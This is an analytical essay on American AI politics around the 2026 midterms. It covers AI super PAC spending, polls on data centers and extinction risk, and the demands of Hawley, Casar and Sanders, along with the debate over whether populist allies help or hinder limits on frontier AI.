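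Bores's race shows that writing a frontier AI law can draw heavy spending against a candidate, and the industry could see his defeat as a warning to other legislators who regulate frontier AI. But it is unclear whether the law caused his defeat, because both networks spent money on the race and primary voters choose among candidates for many reasons.

Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on those races, while its network still held $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which makes it harder to trace what the money paid for. A watchdog says this violates federal disclosure rules.

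White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI committees at $250 million. Their candidates won the safe races, but most of the money spent on competitive races backed losers. Most Republicans supported by AI committees lost, and the committees' biggest bet of the general election failed in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

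Public First had an interest in saying so, and Republicans without any AI money lost as well. A researcher would have to compare candidates who took AI money with similar candidates in similar districts who did not to find out whether voters punished them for it. Members of Congress may conclude that voters did without waiting for that research, and senators who feared that AI committees could end their careers had less reason to after November 3.

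### What the polls measure

Polls suggest that dislike of data centers extended beyond the towns with ballot measures. Giella reported that Gallup found 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, and nearly half are strongly opposed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that large majorities of voters in its exit polls opposed data centers in their community.

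Both results are about data centers nearby. A person can object to a data center near their home and still use a chatbot every day, or accept one being built in another state. Supporters of a national moratorium need people to oppose data centers everywhere, even far from where they live.

The public also takes extinction more seriously than the ballot measures suggest. Giella cited a Politico poll in which about two out of three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. She did not give the date, sample size or exact wording of this poll or of Gallup's, so a few percentage points in either should not be given much weight. The word "moderate" is also vague. One person might use it for a 1 percent chance of extinction, which would already be alarming, and another for a 30 percent chance.

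Voters can see a risk without ranking it as their top issue. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states for its election poll, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reported that about 4 in 10 called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. Most voters were worried about the price of gas and groceries.

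AI may have mattered more than this ranking suggests. A voter angry about an electricity bill that a data center had pushed up would probably have answered "the economy", and so would one who had lost a job to software. Fear of superintelligence is harder to fit under either of the two leading answers. If it moved many votes, it did so mostly among the third of the electorate who gave neither answer, and that third was divided among all the other issues in American politics.

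A September poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and the University of Chicago's energy institute found that Americans were more concerned about AI's effect on the environment than they had been a year earlier. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presented the poll as a rare case of agreement between the parties. This agreement helps explain why so many politicians in both parties felt safe opposing data centers.

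None of these polls can show that AI changed how anyone voted for Congress. A voter could oppose the local data center, believe that AI might kill everyone, and still choose a senator because of grocery prices. To show this, a pollster would have to find people who would have voted differently if the candidates had swapped positions on AI.

### Whether the worries compete

Politicians who combine these causes need to know whether making voters worry about one danger makes them worry less about another. Critics of extinction warnings have long argued that the warnings distract people from the harm AI is doing now. If the critics are right, Sanders would weaken his case about jobs each time he talked about human survival.

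Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, and then reported how concerned they were about different risks. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

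The catastrophic headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophe, while their concern about immediate harms such as bias stayed high. This is evidence against the idea that people who become more worried about one AI risk will worry less about others. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

Casar told Gizmodo in October that the most pressing risks were "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction", according to *America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?* (Wright, 2026). Hoes and Gilardi's evidence suggests that hearing about mass destruction would not make his listeners care less about unemployment and surveillance.

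Someone who mainly wants frontier limits has more reason to worry about the opposite effect, that after a year of campaigning about electricity bills and water, people might come to think of AI as a problem of bills and water and lose interest in superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi's main finding does not settle whether this happens. Their participants read a few headlines, whereas voters hear the same message from politicians for months. The experiments also took place before the agent incidents of 2026, which may have made catastrophe seem less remote.

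Even if worrying about one issue doesn't make people worry less about others, they still have to prioritize when they vote, because a voter with ten concerns can choose only one candidate for the Senate. This may be why so few elections are decided by a risk to humanity that two-thirds of Americans consider real.

### Three demands after the vote

Hawley, Casar and Sanders each responded to the election with a different demand. The week after the vote, Hawley told Senate Republicans to use their last six weeks in the majority to defund Planned Parenthood, impose a moratorium on data centers, suspend the gas tax, fund rural hospitals and pass the SAVE America Act. No Republican senator had called for a federal data center moratorium before, according to a report that VoteWiser reprinted.

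Hawley's spokesperson said the pause should last until Congress passed a "bill of rights" guaranteeing that data centers would not raise people's rates. This condition is far simpler than the ones Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez set, which also cover AI safety, jobs and wealth. Congress could meet it by making developers build their own power plants, and construction could then resume at full speed. Hawley's moratorium sets no limit on frontier AI, and its purpose and the condition for ending it are unrelated to how dangerous the models are.

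The list also left out Hawley's own testing bill, which would put a condition on releasing frontier models, although he had asked for a vote on it in September. With limited time remaining, he chose instead the AI demand that voters had just supported in many towns. A short social media post is not a complete statement of his priorities, and he may have picked items that he thought other Republicans would accept.

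Newsweek looked for senators who might join him. Roger Marshall of Kansas was perhaps the most likely Republican. He said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because "people in Kansas are on fire". Three Kansas measures to ban some data centers passed in November. Blumenthal has worked with Hawley on electricity costs but has not called for a complete moratorium. The economist Matt Hasan warned against confusing a coalition that wants accountability with one that would stop construction nationally. Marshall's support for local moratoriums illustrates the difference, since a senator can defend a town's right to refuse a data center and still want other towns to be free to build one.

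Casar demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which was much narrower and unrelated to data centers. He posted "Ban RSI" in early November, the day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Reason, he said in a podcast interview released on November 11 that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republicans.

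A ban on recursive self-improvement would be a frontier limit. A skinny bill with little else in it could leave out the new federal department and the other five precursor characteristics in the broader Sanders-Casar ban, which might make it easier for Republicans to support. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, already sponsors the Whitesides bill to monitor how well AI systems can do AI research, so at least one Republican has accepted that this ability deserves the government's attention.

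Some support might come from people in the industry. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". But a company could agree with him and still prefer to choose its own constraints. A ban on automating AI research would also affect companies sooner than a ban on superintelligence, because they already use their models to help build new ones. If they thought the skinny bill was more likely to pass than the broad one, they might well fight it harder.

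The skinny bill would also test whether a frontier limit can attract votes without help from other causes. It would address only mass destruction, one of the three risks Casar named in October. It would do very little for a union worried about layoffs and nothing for people who had just voted against a data center. Casar would give up the active support of both groups for the possible votes of Republicans who dislike his economic program. He has not yet shown that those votes exist or released a text.

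Sanders made the broadest demand. In a Senate speech on December 2, he said that AI was "a national emergency" that required "immediate and bold action from Congress". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that his declaration had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. A presidential declaration would allow the use of special powers that Congress has written into other laws, but Trump calls the danger a hoax and is unlikely to make one.

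Sanders's speech put no limits on AI, but the bill he wants Congress to pass would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The Senate held no vote after he spoke, and the bill has not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September.

Sanders again said AI threatens jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being, among other things. But he gave human survival much more attention than he had in his February speech on data centers. He said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people, and quoted researchers and executives who had warned about losing control. According to Curi, Sanders's prepared remarks cited Amodei, Musk, Wang and more than 1,000 scientists. Curi described the speech as part of a political strategy for 2028 that centers on existential risk.

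He also cited recent outages that had disrupted banking, air travel, email and an internal system at the National Security Agency, and said they might be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns" in essential services. The Trump administration said the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. Even if hackers using AI had caused all of them, that would be evidence of misuse, which is a more direct argument for better security than for a ban on superintelligence.

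Like Hawley, Sanders compared AI to a dangerous toy. He said that the government would investigate a company whose toy killed children, and that states would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick. These comparisons work well as arguments for regulating an industry that has almost no federal rules. They are weaker arguments for a ban, because officials close a restaurant after people fall ill, whereas Sanders wants to prohibit a technology before anyone has built it. He made a better argument when he admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

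Sanders told the Senate that voters had sent "an unmistakable message" by restricting data centers, and that Congress should stand up to the money of "the Big Tech oligarchs". Voters' opposition to data centers was clear, but Congress could respond to it by passing Hawley's moratorium or Husted's bill on electricity costs, without banning superintelligence. The election results provide almost no evidence of a mandate for banning superintelligence, though polls provide some, since most people say they see the danger and support a ban.

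Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then decide which bills get votes and which executives have to testify. Gioino expects Sanders to lead the Senate's health and labor committee again. As chair, he could hold hearings on how AI affects workers whenever he liked. To get a vote on the ban, he would still have to persuade the Democrats who will run the Commerce Committee.

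## The dispute over whether populist allies help or hinder frontier limits

Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, but he also campaigns on jobs, electricity bills and the power of oligarchs. People who share his fear of AI disagree about whether combining these issues makes a ban more likely. Some think only populists can raise enough public pressure to overcome the AI companies, while others expect populists to use that pressure for other goals. Outside the AI safety movement, some critics on the left call the subject a distraction from workers, and some on the right say that wealthy donors invented the public revolt.

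### The case for populist allies

People who have never heard of recursive self-improvement are already obstructing the AI industry. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety advocates discuss strategy, argues that "you don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." It counts more than 800 community groups in 49 states that oppose data centers. It reports that local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The groups object to water use, electricity bills and profits for distant shareholders rather than to AI in general.

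People can slow AI without caring about superintelligence. But the figures don't show that local groups would help pass a rule limiting which models a company may train. Better evidence would be a group that kept lobbying for such a rule after it had defeated a nearby data center.

Other advocates argue that public anger will grow whether or not they join in. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people in AI safety long tried to work quietly, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to superintelligence. This left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and "radicalized individuals" are now filling. If so, safety advocates who avoid populists lose the chance to correct exaggerations, such as Bannon's about aquifers, and populism continues anyway.

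Another forum post, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, adds that a broad coalition requires "ideological discomfort". It cites the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who worked with the far right against Vladimir Putin. The example is awkward because Navalny died in prison with Putin still in power.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes concern about concentrated power and wealth as common ground, and suggests sending advocates to unions, churches and town halls. Reducing corporate power and limiting frontier AI overlap as goals, because a frontier limit restrains powerful companies, but they can also conflict. If the government split OpenAI into two companies to reduce its power, they might race each other to build superintelligence.

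Some evidence also suggests that political messages about AI don't rouse people to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political narratives about AI's economic effects in several countries. The narratives changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to take part in political action. These messages were not about extinction, and reading one in a study is very different from seeing construction start nearby. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a populist speech about AI will lead people to protest.

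### Three ways to lose a frontier limit

A populist ally can fail to deliver a frontier limit in three ways. The politician may never write one, as when Hawley asked after the election for a data center pause that would protect electricity customers but do nothing about AI models. The politician may write a safety demand but tie it to other demands, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez did when they made government review of AI products one of eight conditions for ending their moratorium. Or the politician may write a limit and then trade it away for something supporters want more.

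Anyone can find a missing or tied limit by reading the bill, but trades are harder to predict because they usually happen in private and close to a vote. Nobody has publicly traded away a federal frontier limit, perhaps because no such limit has come near a vote. The closest case is Blackburn's short-lived deal with Cruz, in which she would have given up the states' freedom to write frontier laws in return for protections for children and musicians.

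Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue*, published about a week after Sanders introduced the moratorium, argues in detail against relying on populists. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, himself wants rules on catastrophic risks. His central premise is that the groups worried about jobs, wealth and the environment have larger lobbies and more voters than the people who fear a catastrophe. When the two camps' aims conflict, he expects the frontier limit to lose.

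Leicht thinks that often nobody will write a frontier rule. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he argued that a group concerned about labor has no good reason to back one when it could have a bill that deals only with jobs. He developed the point in August 2026 on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*. If unemployment reached 10 percent, he said, people would be more upset that AI systems were suddenly everywhere than that the systems were improving quickly, and politicians would respond by restricting deployment. The companies could obey and keep building more powerful models for their own use, and Leicht thinks the most frightening risks come from models used only inside a company.

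Events since March give this prediction mixed support. Hawley and Warnock both proposed data center pauses with no conditions about AI models. Leicht also warned that a populist coalition might restrict deployment and leave out "restrictions on internal development", but the Sanders-Casar bill six months later covers internal use and even possession. Sanders was therefore willing to write a strict frontier limit with nothing in it about jobs. Leicht could reply that he was predicting what would survive negotiation, and nobody has negotiated over this bill yet.

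Leicht is also suspicious of the politicians' motives. In *Seductive Salience*, he wrote that politicians link any big new issue to the work they already do, so an anti-capitalist like Sanders becomes a pause advocate and an opponent of Big Tech like Hawley becomes a critic of AI labs. This is probably true of both men, but Sanders's earlier work also included warning about threats to humanity's survival. In October 1982, as mayor of Burlington, he wrote to Ronald Reagan that nuclear weapons could "destroy all life on the planet", according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, which is critical of the moratorium.

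Even sincere populist allies might trade away limits on frontier AI. For example, an AI super PAC that could not defeat a popular child-safety bill could offer to stop fighting it if the sponsors removed its one clause on testing frontier models. Leicht doubts that child-safety groups would risk their bill to save the clause. He thinks they might even stop inviting AI safety advocates to meetings, because those advocates attract lobbyists who would otherwise leave the groups alone.

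A company might also offer money. Sanders's wealth fund bill would impose a 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on any AI company with annual gross receipts of at least $200 million, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). A company facing both that tax and a ban on superintelligence might offer some of its stock in exchange for dropping the ban, and a senator who cared most about inequality could find that offer hard to refuse.

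*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls Leicht's scenario niche because it requires safety advocates to have enough influence to make a pause popular but too little to decide what goes into it. The reply predicts that advocates' influence will grow, citing research by the polling firm Blue Rose that AI is gaining importance faster than any other issue. Leicht answered in the comments that a group can help popularize a movement without being able to make it adopt costly policies.

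The data center moratorium supports Leicht on this point, because Hawley adopted the popular part and left out Sanders's conditions on safety and wealth.

Popular causes can still help if advocates use them carefully. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* argues that concern for children might draw legislators' attention to other dangers. Leicht partly agrees. In *AI & Child Safety*, he saw that concern as an opening for broader AI law, and he has praised Encode, a youth group that has made progress by working on sexual abuse material. He prefers narrow groups like this because they know exactly what they want and a larger movement can't easily absorb them. The argument would be stronger if a child-safety law also made companies report dangerous behavior by frontier models, which the GUARD Act would not do.

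### Whether a flawed pause is better than none

Leicht thinks a pause without an enforceable treaty would do more harm than no pause, though in most campaigns a partial victory is better than nothing.

Leicht bases this on an optimistic view of the present. In his view, progress depends on scarce computing power, so it can't suddenly leap ahead. Several private companies share the lead, which gives each a reason to please customers and employees. Democracies control most of the supply chain, so voters have some say over what happens. If the United States paused alone, he expects computing power, money and researchers to move to other countries, under governments that Americans can't influence. He also expects that American politicians would want to announce a victory before the presidential primaries, and would promise to negotiate the treaty later.

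The LessWrong reply rejects this optimism. Its author says a pause would give people more time to make AI safer, and that it matters little which country leads a race that probably ends in extinction. The author also expects national security officials to resist a one-sided pause, and the president to veto it or seek an international pause. Leicht thought this unlikely, because a movement strong enough to persuade 60 senators would probably persuade the president too.

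Leicht says that even someone concerned only with catastrophe should oppose a pause, but that follows only if the person also accepts his view of how dangerous the current course is. A year's delay is worth having if the current course will probably kill everyone, even if the work later resumes somewhere worse, but disrupting a fairly safe course would be reckless.

Leicht prefers a quieter approach. He would start with transparency rules and independent audits and add stricter rules where the auditors found problems. He also proposed a bargain in which the companies would get federal pre-emption of some state AI laws and safety advocates would get binding federal rules for frontier AI. Both sides would negotiate in private at first and use their political money to keep the subject out of campaigns for a while.

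He admits that delaying the public's say troubles him, but argues that elected representatives deserve a chance to find a solution first. A populist would probably call this an agreement among elites to keep the people out, which would be only a slight exaggeration.

The quiet approach has not produced a federal frontier limit either. The FRONTIER Act looks a lot like Leicht's bargain, but the House has not voted on it. In August, Leicht was encouraged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had become closely involved because of cyberattacks. The next month, Trump signed an accord that left the companies to police themselves.

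The critic also asked what Leicht would do if audits showed that an AI system was too dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend work on the model, but only for limited periods. That will not reassure anyone who believes that only a global pause would be safe.

### Whether populists make the issue partisan

Some people who want to ban superintelligence worry that Sanders will turn Republicans against the idea. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, also on LessWrong, calls for a treaty against superintelligence, with inspectors checking how data centers use their computing power. It argues that even a full year without construction might delay frontier AI by only a few months. It also argues that the public would associate AI safety with left-wing politics and weak arguments about water, which opponents would then use against every later bill. The ideal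 outcome, in its view, is for Sanders to get Washington talking about a pause and then lose the vote.

The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a moratorium but raises the same worry about party politics, warning that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could break up local coalitions that include voters from both parties.

That has not happened with data centers. Voters in Ohio towns rejected them eight months after Sanders introduced his bill, and Hawley and Greg Abbott proposed their own moratoriums. In August some Democratic strategists had the opposite fear. The pollster Adam Carlson told Axios that JD Vance might endorse a moratorium before most of the likely Democratic candidates did, which would make them look slow.

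A ban on superintelligence may be more vulnerable than milder bills, since Republicans have signed on to those but not to the Sanders-Casar ban. It is hard to know how much of this is a reaction to Sanders, because many Republicans would oppose a new federal department with the power to stop companies, whoever proposed it. A good test would be whether a Republican who supported monitoring AI research changed position after Sanders endorsed the idea.

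Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, thinks people who fear AI belong more naturally on the right. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that some AI ethics advocates on the progressive left hate technology too much to take superintelligence seriously, because that would mean believing Big Tech was about to do something meaningful. Bannon and Beck fit this theory, but Sanders does not.

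Ball's objection to the October 2025 statement is more useful. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. Ball pointed out that any specific version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". His point held for the Sanders-Casar bill, which at least one group that fears superintelligence declined to support. But the statement may still have been useful, because a campaign usually needs a broad demand before anyone will work on the details.

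Leicht objected that Congress rarely passes ideas that begin with the far left and far right. He gave the example of capping credit card interest rates, on which Sanders and Hawley also agree. "Clown cars rarely fit 60 U.S. Senators," he wrote. He added that centrists may attack a moratorium to prove that their own proposals aren't hostile to technology, and noted that Warner and Fetterman did so within hours.

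His critic replied that the political climate is changing quickly and that a policy succeeds only if it solves the problem, which a centrist law might not do. That is a fair standard for judging laws, but a bill that would solve the problem still needs 60 Senate votes.

Campaigners often say that radicals help moderates by making them look reasonable. Leicht argued that this works only when moderates want a milder version of the same thing, and in the spring he could find none who did. By the end of September, however, members of both parties had sponsored milder bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act.

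Sanders may not deserve the credit, though. The kill switch bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, Mowshowitz wrote in September that people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic led many more to do so. He described the Sanders-Casar ban as part of that week's news and added, "Suddenly it is not so crazy to think such a thing might pass." On his account, the incidents and the insiders changed what politicians could say, and Sanders had a bill ready when that happened.

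### Whether superintelligence distracts from workers

Some critics think that talk of superintelligence crowds out other subjects. An essay excerpted by RealClearBooks as *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) says that it has "colonized our collective imagination". Critics on the left often add that such talk takes time away from discussing layoffs or surveillance, and that it flatters AI companies by implying that their products are powerful enough to end the world.

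Warnings about AI may flatter the companies, but a model that impresses investors can still be dangerous. It is also hard to describe a bill that would send executives to prison as flattery. If AI companies welcomed a binding ban, that would be good evidence that they benefit from the fear, but the largest AI super PAC network opposed the legislator who wrote the fairly mild RAISE Act.

The claim about attention also has little support. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, warnings of catastrophe did not reduce people's concern about immediate harms. In Congress, bills on other subjects have, if anything, crowded out frontier limits, since the GUARD Act passed a committee unanimously while Hawley's testing bill did not advance. Sanders did not drop his wealth fund to make room for the ban.

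A more modest version of the criticism is harder to answer. A company may prefer to discuss future machines rather than its current layoffs, because promising to be careful later costs less than paying workers now. Sanders demands both, but a politician who talked only about superintelligence could help companies avoid discussing layoffs.

Other writers on the left reject the choice between the two. Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats extinction and lost livelihoods as results of the same concentration of power, which AI takes to its "most radical, existential form". Liberal Currents' *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that people who dismiss AI as hype miss its political uses, such as mass-producing far-right propaganda.

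The hype argument creates a practical problem for Sanders. Leicht observed that many of the people most inclined to worry about AI also think it is a scam, and like to hear that technology elites are "boiling the oceans for nothing". These people will help block a data center but will see no reason to ban a superintelligence they think companies could never build. To keep their support, Sanders would have to convince them that AI works.

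### Whether donors created the revolt

Allies of the industry say that rich people who fear AI have bought a popular movement. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the conservative outlet Dossier, accuses "AI doomsayers" of building a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the right. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement whose wealthy supporters have funded much AI safety work. The article's main target is Humans First, the group that organized Bannon's May letter to Trump.

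The accusation combines the claim that donors paid for organizations and events with the claim that they created the opinions people express there. The first claim could easily be true without the second.

There is reasonable evidence that donors paid for some of this activity. The Future of Life Institute organized both the October 2025 statement and the assembly where Sanders and Bannon spoke, and its largest gift came from a cryptocurrency fortune. It is less clear whether donors paid for Humans First. American law requires super PACs to name their donors, but most nonprofits can withhold donors' names from their public tax returns. Charities do list their larger grants to other American organizations, so researchers can sometimes trace money through the giver's return, often more than a year late. Dossier's account of who is behind Humans First should be treated as an allegation unless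 such records support it.

The evidence that donors created the opinions is much weaker. Dossier concedes that Bannon and Beck may be sincere, since both spent years warning about transhumanism and Silicon Valley's power. It says the organizers "harvested" these older views, but nearly every political campaign harvests existing opinions. The data center moratorium came from environmentalists, and Hawley's quarrel with Big Tech is older than his AI bills.

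The accusation would be better supported if a politician changed position soon after receiving money, or if local groups turned out to depend on a few AI safety donors. Even that would not show that the danger was imaginary, but voters would have good reason to want to know who was paying, just as they would with the AI industry's super PACs.

The accusation is weak, but advocates can't ignore it. Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025 that politicians don't care much about the few thousand votes in an activist group. They treat the group as a sign of what millions of other people think, unless they believe somebody paid for it. He wrote that senior Trump administration officials were already watching where AI safety money went and dismissing much of the advice they could trace to its major funders.

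Leicht thought the 2025 campaign to protect state AI laws from a federal block worked because senators believed the opposition was genuine. PauseAI, an activist group opposed to advanced AI, also took part, but Bannon's listeners were far more vocal. A populist with his own audience is therefore most useful to safety advocates when they have not organized or paid for his campaign, but then they have little control over what he asks for.
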